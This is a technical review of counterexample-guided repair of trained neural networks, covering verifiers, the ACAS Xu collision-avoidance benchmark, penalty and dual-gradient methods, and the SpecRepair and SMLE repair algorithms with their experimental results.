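# Counterexample-guided repair of trained neural networks with penalty and dual gradient methods

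## Safety properties, counterexamples and constrained optimisation

Counterexample-guided repair methods correct trained neural networks that violate a stated safety requirement. A search program looks for a counterexample, an input on which the network violates the requirement. A second program then changes the network's weights until the network behaves correctly on that input, and the search starts again. Researchers have applied these methods to aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers and models whose predictions should not depend on a person's race.

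Many of these methods change the weights by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that measures error, and then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. For repair, the loss includes an extra term that measures how badly the network violates the requirement.

### Properties and verifiers

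A network computes a function f from a list of input numbers x to a list of output numbers. A property is a requirement of the form

for every x: if Q(x), then R(f(x)),

where Q is a condition on the input and R a condition on the output. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, state it more generally, with Q and R ranging over k inputs at once. A property with k = 1 is a trace property; with two or more inputs it is relational. Monotonicity is relational: if x′ ≤ x″, then f(x′) ≤ f(x″). No single input can violate it, because the requirement compares two outputs. A counterexample is therefore an input, or a pair of inputs, for which Q holds and R fails.

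Gradient methods need a measure of how badly an output violates a property, not only whether it does. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) therefore uses a satisfaction function for each property, which is zero or positive exactly when the output satisfies R. Its distance below zero is the violation. If R requires that the first output not be the largest, the satisfaction function can be the largest of the other outputs minus the first. If the first output is 3.1 and the largest of the others is 2.8, the violation is 0.3, which gradient steps can reduce.

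Testing cannot prove that a property holds, because there are effectively infinitely many inputs. A verifier is a program that either proves the property or returns a counterexample. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Incomplete verifiers run faster by computing with a set of outputs larger than the true one, but sometimes they can only answer "unknown".

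*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how a verifier can fail to prove a true property. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂, then y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it stays between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only intervals bounds y₁ and y₂ each between −2 and 2. It does not track their dependence on the same inputs, so it bounds z between −4 and 4 and cannot prove the true property "z is at most 3". This error is safe because any property that holds for every value in the larger set also holds for the true set.

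A falsifier is a weaker tool than a verifier because it only searches for counterexamples. It is usually fast, but if it finds none, the network may still violate the property.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used an early prototype of these networks as the case study for their verifier.

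Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

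Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory if the intruder is far away and much slower than our own aircraft. Q requires a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. R requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not be the highest, and therefore worst, of the five.

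Of the 36 networks to which property 2 applies, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, since the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. For property 8, by contrast, the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and retraining was planned to fix it. Property 2 nevertheless became a common target for repair, and *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a running example. Repair methods take the property as given, and verifiers do not assess whether it captures what matters in flight.

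### Why checking is hard

Nearly all the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). Once one fixes which ReLUs are on (passing their input through unchanged) and which are off (outputting zero), the network only adds and multiplies by constants. If the conditions Q and R are linear, searching for a counterexample is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

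A cleverer algorithm cannot be expected to remove this obstacle in every case, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argue this by a translation from 3-SAT, the classic problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

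equals 1 if at least one of the three alternatives is true and 0 if none is, and it needs only one ReLU. Add up these values over n clauses, and the sum reaches n only when every clause holds. The property "the sum stays below n" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

The original proof had gaps, including in how it treated those nearly-0 and nearly-1 inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, closed them and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem takes only polynomial time when that number is bounded. Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes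 that this is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer when the property is just an upper limit on a single output.

These are worst-case results, and verification is easier in practice. Katz and colleagues found that after their program had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, it often didn't need to split on the rest. Even so, checking property 1 took about 110 hours in total on 41 networks, and four more ran out of time. The field's annual competition still uses the benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The competition also includes 3-SAT formulas encoded as ReLU networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without. These help catch bugs in verifiers because the right answers are known in advance.

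For repair the cost matters twice over, because a repair method may have to call the verifier after every change to the weights.

### Repair as a constrained problem

Repair means changing a trained network's weights so that it satisfies a property it violated. That alone is too easy. A network that gives the same harmless output everywhere satisfies many properties and is useless. So the methods look for the weights θ that

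minimise J(θ), subject to: the satisfaction function is at least 0 for every input allowed by Q,

where J measures what the repair costs. Two choices of J dominate.

In the first version, J is the training loss, and repair means satisfying the property while losing as little accuracy as possible. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use this version. It directly protects what users of the network care about, but it needs training data or a substitute.

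The second choice of J is the distance between the new weights and the old ones. The solution is the projection of the network onto the property, which changes the weights as little as possible while making the property hold. This requires no data. However, a small change in weights is only a proxy for a small change in behaviour, and Bauer-Marquart and colleagues criticise an earlier method of this type because it may harm accuracy.

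In both versions the constraint hides infinitely many constraints, one for each input that Q allows. Boetius and colleagues point out that this makes repair a robust optimisation problem, and that the usual procedure replaces it with a series of finite ones:

1. Run the verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise add the counterexample to a list.
3. Change the weights so as to minimise J subject to the property holding at every input on the list. Return to step 1.

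The alternation of search and repair is the outer loop. Where gradient steps carry out step 3, those steps form the inner loop.

A model with a single weight illustrates this. Let f(x) = θx, where training has set θ = 2, and require the output to be at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1. In the projection version, J = (θ − 2)². Suppose the verifier first returns x = 0.6, where the output is 1.2. The constraint 0.6θ ≤ 1 allows θ up to about 1.67, and the inner loop stops there. The verifier then returns x = 0.8, and θ falls to 1.25. Next it returns x = 1, θ falls to 1, and the following call produces a proof. If the verifier had first returned x = 1, where the violation is largest, one round would have been enough. For a real network, it is harder to determine whether the outer loop ends at all, and this depends partly on which counterexamples the verifier returns.

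After the first round, the inner loop had succeeded in making the model satisfy the property at x = 0.6, but the model still violated it at 0.8. The inner loop ensures the property only for the inputs on the list, so a verifier's proof is needed to cover the rest. This is why Bauer-Marquart and colleagues can use a fast falsifier for most of the search but still finish with a verifier.

The repaired model's output at x = 1 is also exactly 1, which is on the boundary, where rounding errors can determine whether the property appears to hold. Ladner and colleagues describe a rule introduced in 2026 for such cases. A counterexample whose outputs violate the property only if a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Someone repairing a network can avoid the problem by requiring a small positive margin instead of zero.

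### Penalties and multipliers

Gradient descent minimises a single quantity and has no built-in way to enforce constraints, so the inner loop must turn the constrained problem into a loss. The last round of the example, which minimises (θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, is enough to compare the main ways of doing this. Its solution is the projection, θ = 1.

A penalty adds a cost for violation, multiplied by a penalty weight. Take the quadratic penalty first, which for θ above 1 gives the loss

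(θ − 2)² + μ(θ − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = 1 + 1/(1 + μ). The remaining violation is 1/(1 + μ), which is 0.1 when μ = 9 and 0.01 when μ = 99. It is positive for every finite μ, so a verifier would still reject the model. Near the boundary, the slope of the penalty approaches zero while the original objective still pushes θ upwards, so the two balance at a point that violates the constraint. Raising μ also makes the loss more sharply curved, and gradient descent can then converge to the minimum only with steps smaller than 1/(1 + μ).

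The alternative is a penalty proportional to the violation itself:

(θ − 2)² + λ·max(0, θ − 1).

This penalty's slope does not shrink as the violation gets smaller. For λ below 2 the minimum lies at θ = 2 − λ/2, so λ = 1 leaves θ at 1.5. From λ = 2 onwards the minimum is exactly θ = 1, because the penalty's slope is then at least as steep as the objective's at that point. A finite penalty weight is therefore enough to reach the constrained minimum, a property called exactness that holds for larger problems under certain conditions. The weight must be large enough, though, and for a network nobody knows the threshold beforehand. The loss also has a kink at θ = 1, and gradient descent with a fixed step size tends to jump back and forth across it.

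Dual ascent finds the weight by itself. It starts from the Lagrangian, the objective plus the constraint times a non-negative number λ, the multiplier:

(θ − 2)² + λ(θ − 1).

The method alternates two moves. The primal step lowers the Lagrangian by changing θ. The dual step raises it by changing λ, and since the derivative with respect to λ is θ − 1, the multiplier grows in proportion to the current violation. If each primal step goes all the way to the minimum, θ = 2 − λ/2, and each dual step adds the violation to λ, the first rounds run as follows:

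| Round | λ | θ after the primal step | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The violation halves each time, λ approaches 2 and θ approaches 1. The threshold for the exact penalty was also 2 because it equals the multiplier at the solution. This multiplier measures how fast the best objective value falls as the constraint is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best value of (θ − 2)² by about 0.02, twice the relaxation.

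Minimising fully over a network's weights between dual steps would take too much computation, so Francobaldi and colleagues take one gradient step on the weights and then one on the multiplier. They use this scheme for training, with the ordinary loss as the objective, and for projection, with the squared distance from the original weights as the objective. Neither the exact threshold nor the steady halving necessarily carries over to networks, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights.

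Francobaldi and colleagues also update their multiplier differently from the textbook method. In the Lagrangian above, the dual step reduces a multiplier that has grown too large. For example, λ = 3 gives θ = 0.5, which leaves slack in the constraint, so the dual step lowers λ to 2.5. Francobaldi and colleagues multiply λ by max(0, violation), which is never negative, so their dual step can raise the multiplier but cannot lower it. Their scheme is in effect the proportional penalty with a weight that increases for as long as a violation remains.

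## SpecRepair: retraining with growing penalties

SpecRepair resumes a network's training with an added penalty for each known counterexample. If a counterexample survives the training run, its penalty weight doubles and training starts again. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built the method from existing parts. A general-purpose optimiser searches for counterexamples, ordinary gradient training removes them, and a verifier checks the result. SpecRepair is close to the simplest possible penalty method, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate designs.

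### Turning a property into a number

The output condition R often combines several comparisons with "and" and "or". SpecRepair takes it as a list of clauses that must all hold, each offering one or more alternatives. Every comparison becomes a number that is negative when the comparison fails, so "y₁ is at most y₂" becomes y₂ − y₁. The satisfaction function is then

f(y) = the minimum over all clauses of the maximum over the comparisons in that clause.

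The maximum is there because one true alternative satisfies a clause, and the minimum because one failed clause violates the property.

Property 2 of ACAS Xu has one clause, so its satisfaction function is only a maximum. Property 8 needs both a minimum and a maximum. When an intruder is behind the aircraft on nearly the same heading, the property requires "clear of conflict" or "weak left" to have the lowest score. Each of the other three advisories must therefore score higher than at least one of these two, which gives three clauses with two comparisons each.

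Suppose a network outputs 4 for clear of conflict, 3 for weak left, 5 for weak right, 1 for strong left and 6 for strong right. The clause for weak right has the value max(5 − 4, 5 − 3) = 2, the clause for strong right has the value 3, and the clause for strong left has the value max(1 − 4, 1 − 3) = −2. The minimum is −2, so the property fails with a violation of 2. This violation depends only on the scores for strong left and weak left, so a gradient step raises the first relative to the second, regardless of the other three outputs.

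### Searching for the worst violation

To find a counterexample, SpecRepair minimises f(network(x)) over the inputs that Q allows. A purely local search can get stuck at an input where the value is positive even though it is negative elsewhere, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use global optimisers, which explore the whole input region. These need only the network's outputs, so the search works for any architecture.

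Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared three such optimisers on property 2 with all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Differential evolution, which repeatedly recombines a population of candidate inputs, was the fastest. SHGO, which uses a mesh over the input region to decide where to start local searches, found the worst violations and evaluated the network only a few times. The third, basin hopping, alternates random jumps with local descent. The search could stop at the first negative value, but they found that continuing to the minimum led to more successful repairs. A later analysis by two of them examines how this choice affects whether the outer loop ends.

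Boetius and colleagues report that the search's runtime grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five. It was about ten times faster than their verifier on ACAS Xu, but on a small image classifier with 784 inputs it was not significantly faster and tended to find milder violations.

### Retraining and doubling

The repair step receives the network, a training set and the counterexamples found so far, and works as follows:

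1. Give each counterexample xᵢ a penalty weight μᵢ = 1.
2. Train the network on its original loss plus the sum of μᵢ · max(0, −f(network(xᵢ))).
3. Check every counterexample. If the network still violates the property at xᵢ, double μᵢ.
4. If any violation remains, return to step 2. Otherwise pass the network back to the search.

This is the proportional penalty from the previous section. Boetius and colleagues use its standard name, the L₁ penalty. In that section's one-weight example, SpecRepair's rule would start at μ = 1 and reach the threshold of 2 after one doubling.

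Doubling finds an unknown threshold quickly. If the threshold were 1,000, ten doublings from a starting weight of 1 would give 1,024. Whenever the starting weight is too small, the final weight is at most twice what was needed. But each doubling requires another training run, and the weight doubles whether a counterexample misses by 0.001 or by 100, whereas in dual ascent the multiplier grows in proportion to the violation.

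Each counterexample has its own weight, so one that is hard to repair does not raise the weights of the others. The weights never decrease, but even a large weight has no effect on the loss while the network satisfies the specification at that counterexample, because the term it multiplies is zero.

A starting weight that is too large can make the network less accurate than necessary. When Boetius and colleagues used SpecRepair again in 2023, they lowered the starting weight from 1 to 1/16 and recommended tuning it to the size of the violations. They also required the satisfaction function to reach 0.0001 instead of zero. With this margin, a training run that ends slightly short of its target can still satisfy the property.

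### The verifier's part

When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, SpecRepair uses the verifier ERAN for the final proof, which does not depend on how well the optimiser or the training worked.

The verifier is meant to run once and return a proof. Boetius and colleagues found that it often returned more counterexamples after the fast search had stopped finding any, and the network then needed several more repairs. ERAN can also return "unknown" when it reaches an internal time limit. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues left that limit at its default and counted such cases as unrepaired.

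### Results on ACAS Xu

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested 36 repair cases, each with a limit of three hours. In 33 of them the network violated property 2. The other three concerned property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties on one network. They compared SpecRepair with three methods:

- nRepair, introduced in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), which divides the input region into partitions and modifies a small number of neurons.
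- DL2, which translates logical constraints into a loss and gives that loss a fixed weight. They ran it with five different weights.
- Minimal modification, which uses a verifier to compute the smallest change of the weights.

The training data for ACAS Xu is not public, so the SpecRepair experiments sampled inputs uniformly and used the original network's outputs as the correct answers. Accuracy here means how often the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original.

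| Method | Cases repaired | Median accuracy | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 seconds |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 seconds |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | 10,832 seconds |

nRepair repaired one more case than SpecRepair and was more than fifty times faster. But it changed about one advisory in eight, whereas SpecRepair changed about one in two hundred. For a collision-avoidance system that otherwise works, this is a strong argument for SpecRepair. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* reports that nRepair repaired 98.46% of the partitions on ACAS Xu, but a network satisfies a property only if it does so in every partition, so this figure cannot be compared with a count of repaired networks.

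All 28 of SpecRepair's successful repairs were on property 2. It failed on the other three cases, as did every competing method. The experiment therefore shows that SpecRepair could repair one property on many similar networks, but gives no evidence that it could handle several properties at once on ACAS Xu.

The median also does not show how badly one repair failed. SpecRepair's repaired version of network N₂,₇ agreed with the original on only 14.5% of the sampled inputs. Its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average, so presumably on many inputs the two lowest scores were so close that small changes switched their order. ERAN had correctly proved that the repaired network satisfies property 2, but that property does not require the other advisories to stay the same.

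Verification took most of the time. An appendix gives median times of 265 seconds for verification, 13 for retraining and 7 for the search. It lists the total as 300 seconds, which does not match the 573 in the main results. Verifiers have since become much faster. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three tools each solved every ACAS Xu instance within the competition's 116-second limit. Those instances use the original networks, and repaired ones may be harder to verify because their outputs can lie close to the boundary of the property. Even so, runtimes and "unknown" results from 2021 are a poor guide to what the same algorithm could do now.

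The rerun by Boetius and colleagues supports this. With the same repair step and three-hour limit, they repaired all 34 networks that violate property 2, with a median accuracy of at least 99.5%. They attribute the higher success rate to a better interaction with the verifier. The accuracy of N₂,₇ again fell to 14.5% when the fast search supplied the counterexamples, but stayed at 99.5% when the verifier did. Whether the repaired network is usable can therefore depend on which violations the method finds first.

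### Results on images

The two image benchmarks test local robustness, which means that the network must assign the same class to every image whose pixels are all within 0.03 of those in a given image. Each benchmark has 100 cases, each with one given image.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used a 97.8%-accurate network that its developers had already trained for robustness. SpecRepair repaired all 100 cases in a median of 164 seconds, with a median accuracy of 96.0% after repair. nRepair repaired 84 cases with an accuracy of 97.3% in 36 seconds, and DL2 repaired ten. Retraining took 161 of SpecRepair's 164 seconds and verification less than one, so a faster verifier would have saved almost no time.

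SpecRepair could also make the network robust around several images at once. It succeeded with all ten groups of ten images, where the median accuracy fell to 93.1%, and with three of four groups of 25. nRepair failed on every group. However, SpecRepair lowered accuracy by almost two percentage points when repairing for a single image and by nearly five for ten images, and MNIST contains 70,000 images. With such losses in accuracy, the method can correct particular faults but cannot make a classifier robust in general.

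DL2's results on MNIST show why a fixed penalty weight is awkward. None of its five weights repaired more than six of the 100 cases, and different cases needed different weights. In several cases, a weight of 0.2 succeeded where 0.5 failed. In the one-weight example, every penalty weight above the threshold works. Gradient training on a network does not guarantee this, so doubling the penalty weight can also make the result worse. Comparing DL2 with SpecRepair does not isolate the effect of doubling, however, because DL2 also used a different loss and lacked SpecRepair's rule for stopping once the violations were gone.

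On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, SpecRepair repaired 88 of 100 cases in a median of 4,270 seconds, and DL2 repaired all of them. Median accuracy was 69.6% for SpecRepair and 61.8% for DL2, both higher than the original network's 58.6%, probably because the network had not finished learning and the extra training improved it. This benchmark is therefore of little use for measuring how much accuracy is lost through repair. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe DL2 as six times slower, but they added up its runtimes for all five weights. An average run took roughly 5,300 seconds, only about a quarter longer than SpecRepair.

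### Data, side effects and unbounded doubling

Retraining needs data, and *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) objects that this makes it impractical when a network comes from a third party or its training data is private. *PRUNE* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that the outcome of retraining is partly random. Sampling the old network, as in the ACAS Xu experiments, avoids the data problem when the network has few inputs and the whole input region is meaningful. It would not work for photographs, since nearly all random arrangements of pixels are noise. Training on these samples also makes the new network copy the old one's mistakes. A sample from inside the violating region works against the repair, because the original loss pulls the output back towards the value the penalty is meant to change.

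SpecRepair can change every weight, so removing a counterexample may alter the network's behaviour on unrelated inputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* criticises retraining for this and proposes REASSURE, which leaves the network as it is and adds a small patch network that acts only near the faulty inputs. However, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) tried REASSURE on a controller and could not certify the result, because the verifier did not support the patched architecture. A retrained network keeps its architecture, so any verifier that could check it before can still be used. The 2026 experiments nevertheless confirm the criticism of global changes, since the newer method, ReachECO, was faster and changed the controllers' behaviour less than baselines that looped verification and fine-tuning.

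In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) extended gradient-based repair to agents that learn by trial and error. Their algorithm repairs the agent together with a safety critic, a second model that estimates how safe the agent's behaviour is.

The repair step also has no limit on the number of doublings, because the published algorithm leaves its loop only when every listed counterexample is gone. If the network cannot satisfy the property at all of them, the weights double until time runs out. After twenty doublings, a weight that started at 1 exceeds a million, and the original loss, which is supposed to preserve accuracy, has almost no influence while the violation lasts. Doubling also does not help where the satisfaction function is flat, which can happen when the relevant ReLUs are all off, because the gradient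 of the penalty is then zero whatever the weight. Boetius and colleagues construct a small network on which gradient-based repair fails for this reason.

Some of their experiments also failed in the repair step. On a network with only 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two particles will collide, 10 to 12% of repairs failed, depending on which tool searched for counterexamples. Across all their benchmarks, repairs failed either because they reached the time limit or because the repair step could not remove the known counterexamples. The outer loop did not run for an unusually large number of rounds in any of the failed cases.

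## SMLE: exact projection of the output layer

In SpecRepair, a verifier has to analyse the whole network, which took most of the time on ACAS Xu, and the gradient steps meant to remove the counterexamples can fail. SMLE (Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation; Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) avoids both problems by adding two small models that limit the values the large part of the network can pass to its last layer. A solver can then search for counterexamples without examining the large part, and compute the smallest change to the last layer that removes them, with no step size or penalty weight to tune.

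SMLE trains a network from scratch, then repairs it in a final phase. This phase alternates between searching for counterexamples and projecting the output layer until the search proves that the property holds.

### Clipping the embedding into a box

Most networks can be divided into two parts. The backbone contains nearly all the layers and turns the input x into a vector z, the embedding. The output layer is an affine map, g(z) = b + Wz, where W is a matrix of weights and b is an offset. In a classifier, its outputs are the class scores.

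SMLE adds a pair of auxiliary bounds. These are two small trainable models that receive the same input x and give a lower limit lᵢ(x) and an upper limit uᵢ(x) for each coordinate of the embedding. Before the embedding reaches the output layer, the network clips each coordinate:

clipped zᵢ = max(lᵢ(x), min(uᵢ(x), zᵢ)).

Clipping to bounds of −2 and 2 leaves a coordinate of 1.3 unchanged and reduces a coordinate of 3.4 to 2. The vectors within the bounds form the overapproximation box for x. Clipping keeps every input to the output layer inside this box whatever the backbone computes, so this guarantee requires no proof about the backbone.

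The bounds can be constants, linear functions of the input or small networks. Training can push a coordinate's lower bound above its upper bound. The formula then returns the lower bound, and the backbone no longer affects that coordinate.

### Searching the box instead of the backbone

An ordinary verifier looks for an input x for which Q(x) holds and R(f(x)) fails. Francobaldi and Lombardi replace this with a search for a pair:

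an input x and a vector z̄ such that Q(x) holds, z̄ lies in the box for x, and R(g(z̄)) fails.

The backbone does not appear in this problem, so the solver may choose any z̄ in the box, even one the backbone cannot produce.

The search is sound because every output of the network is g(z̄) for some z̄ in the box, so if no vector in any allowed box violates the property, no output of the network does either. It is incomplete because the box also contains vectors that the backbone never produces. For example, suppose the embedding has one coordinate with constant bounds of −2 and 2, the output layer has w = 1 and b = 0, and the property requires an output of at most 1. The search returns z̄ = 2, which gives an output of 2. If the backbone never produces a value above 0.9, the network satisfies the property and the counterexample is false.

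In exchange, the search takes little computation. If the bounds are linear in the input and Q and R consist of linear inequalities, it requires solving one linear program for each inequality in R that could fail. The implementation instead solves a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, because it looks for especially useful counterexamples and allows for crossed bounds. Such programs can take exponential time in the worst case. But with linear bounds, the number of these variables depends on the size of the embedding and the number of inequalities, not on the depth of the backbone.

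In the doctoral thesis *SMiLE*, Francobaldi (2026) trained small networks without enforcing any property and searched them for violations of ten properties. About 15% of the counterexamples were false. The bounds had drifted apart during training, since a wide box lets the backbone work without being clipped. Adding a penalty on the size of the box to the loss reduced this share to below 2% for the two best penalties, with little effect on the validation loss. Real violations were probably common in these networks because their training had ignored the properties, so false counterexamples may make up a larger share in a network that almost satisfies its property.

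The same experiments compared the box search with exact searches that include the backbone. The box search always finished within the 300-second limit, and its runtime did not grow with the size of the backbone. The exact searches often ran out of time on the more complex networks. But the largest backbone had only 72 ReLUs, far fewer than the ACAS Xu networks that the best verifiers now check within two minutes. The comparison therefore shows how much the box helps a general-purpose solver. Its advantage over a specialised verifier could be much smaller on networks of this size.

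### The quadratic program

The ideal repair would be the smallest change to b and W that makes R(g(z̄)) hold for every allowed input and every z̄ in its box. This again imposes infinitely many constraints, so Francobaldi and Lombardi use the usual loop of search and repair, which they call delayed constraint generation. Each round stores the embedding z̄ of the new counterexample, deleting the oldest one if the memory is full, and then computes the smallest change to the output layer that makes R hold at every stored embedding.

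The projection can ignore the input x because the output layer depends only on z̄. For a fixed z̄, the output b + Wz̄ is linear in b and W, so each linear inequality in R becomes a linear inequality on the weights. The projection therefore minimises a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities. This is a quadratic program with a single solution, which a solver can find in polynomial time.

In the example above, z̄ = 2 gives the program

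minimise b² + (w − 1)², subject to b + 2w ≤ 1.

Its solution is b = −0.2 and w = 0.6, giving an output of −0.2 + 1.2 = 1. The weight changes twice as much as the offset because the embedding multiplies it by 2. Lowering only the offset would require b = −1, a squared change of 1 instead of 0.2. After the repair the output still increases with z, so 2 is still the worst point in the box, and the next search proves the property. False counterexamples do not invalidate the proof, but they can reduce accuracy. If the backbone never exceeded 0.9, for example, this repair was unnecessary and lowered the output at z = 0.9 from 0.9 to 0.34.

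For a single property, the projection always has a solution if any output satisfies R, because setting W to zero and b to such an output makes the network return that output for every input. SpecRepair's inner loop is not guaranteed to find a solution, since its gradient steps can stall. But a constant network is useless, and the quadratic program has no term for accuracy, so the method relies on the smallest change to W and b being harmless.

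How much harm the projection does depends heavily on the width of the box. Suppose the output must stay between −1 and 1. With bounds of −2 and 2 on the embedding, the projection gives b = 0 and w = 0.5. With bounds of −20 and 20, it gives w = 0.05, and the output hardly responds to the embedding. The quadratic program cannot narrow the box, because the bounds are not among its variables. Francobaldi and colleagues found that projecting with fixed bounds made the output layer almost constant for relational properties, where the two embeddings can lie at opposite corners of their boxes. SMiLE therefore also changes the bounds, using gradient steps.

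With the two-sided limit, a series of exact projections also need not add up to the exact projection. If b = 0 and w = 1 again, with bounds of −2 and 2, and the search returns z̄ = 2 first, the first repair gives b = −0.2 and w = 0.6, as before. The output at z̄ = −2 is now −1.4, which is too low. A second repair from these weights gives b = −0.12 and w = 0.44. The property now holds throughout the box, but the total squared change is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the true projection. The pseudocode in Francobaldi's thesis also starts each program from the current weights.

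Measuring every change from the original weights would give the true projection here if the memory held both embeddings. If it held only one, the loop would never end, because each repair would bring back the violation that the previous one had removed.

### Choosing strong counterexamples

Any counterexample would suffice, but weak ones slow the loop, as in the one-weight example of the first section. Francobaldi and Lombardi treat Q and R as conditions that are either true or false, so there is no ready measure of violation. They define the strength of a counterexample as the size of the change to the output layer needed to resolve it. To keep the computation manageable, they consider only changes δ to the offset, which shift the output from y to y + δ.

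This still leaves one optimisation problem inside another, because the solver has to find the pair (x, z̄) whose smallest sufficient shift is largest. For linear inequalities, the inner problem has a formula. In the extended version of *SMLE*, Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) derive it for a single inequality a·y ≤ r. The Lagrangian is

½‖δ‖² + λ(a·(y + δ) − r).

Setting its derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −λa. If y violates the inequality, the smallest shift brings the output exactly to the limit, so λ = (a·y − r)/(a·a). For example, suppose the outputs are 3 and 1, and the property requires that the first not exceed the second. Then a = (1, −1), r = 0 and the violation a·y − r is 2. Since a·a = 2, λ = 1 and δ = (−1, 1), which makes both outputs 2.

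The size of the shift is proportional to the violation, so the search can maximise the sum of max(0, a·y − r) over all inequalities in R without solving the inner problem. This sum only approximates the original measure. It treats the inequalities separately, although one shift might resolve several of them, and it drops the factor a/(a·a), so multiplying an inequality by ten makes its violations count ten times as much. Neither simplification affects soundness, because the maximum is zero exactly when there is no counterexample.

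Mutually exclusive labels require a different quadratic program. A multi-label classifier predicts every label whose score is at least zero, and the property forbids certain pairs of labels from appearing together. If the two labels in a forbidden pair have scores of 0.4 and 2.5, lowering the first score below zero is enough to remove the violation. The strength of a counterexample is therefore the smaller of the two scores. In the projection, the solver has to choose which of the two labels to drop for each stored embedding. This choice adds 0-or-1 variables to the program, which is then no longer guaranteed to be solvable in polynomial time.

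### Training and benchmarks

During training, SMLE runs one round of search and projection after every gradient step. The gradient step can change the backbone, the bounds and the output layer to improve accuracy, and the projection then corrects the output layer. Because the bounds keep changing, an old embedding in the memory may no longer lie in any box. This problem disappears in the final phase, when the gradient steps stop and only the output layer changes.

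Francobaldi and Lombardi tested the method on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Property | Tasks × properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression | Predict powers of the sum of 2, 4 or 8 inputs | Random linear inequalities on inputs and outputs | 9 × 6 |
| Time series | Predict the next 4 values from the last 8 | Consecutive predictions differ by no more than a limit taken from the data | 25 × 3 |
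| Multi-label classification | Assign up to 6 to 14 labels | Rare pairs of labels never appear together | 5 × 3 |

They compared SMLE with two simpler ways of enforcing a property. The first changes each forbidden output in the training data to the most likely allowed one, then trains an ordinary network. The second trains normally and corrects each output in the same way when the network is used. As a reference, they also corrected the true test outputs, which shows the best accuracy that any network obeying the property could reach.

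All 144 SMLE networks in this comparison reached zero violation, so each ended with a proof. A memory of one embedding was enough for the linear properties, but exclusive labels needed ten.

Relabelling gave no such assurance. On the synthetic tasks, networks trained on relabelled data violated the property on more than 50% of the test inputs in the worst cases. Francobaldi puts the average violation rate for the hardest properties at almost 20%. On these properties the relabelled networks scored above the reference, which is possible only by violating the property. Good training examples are evidently not enough to make a network obey a property even on all the test inputs.

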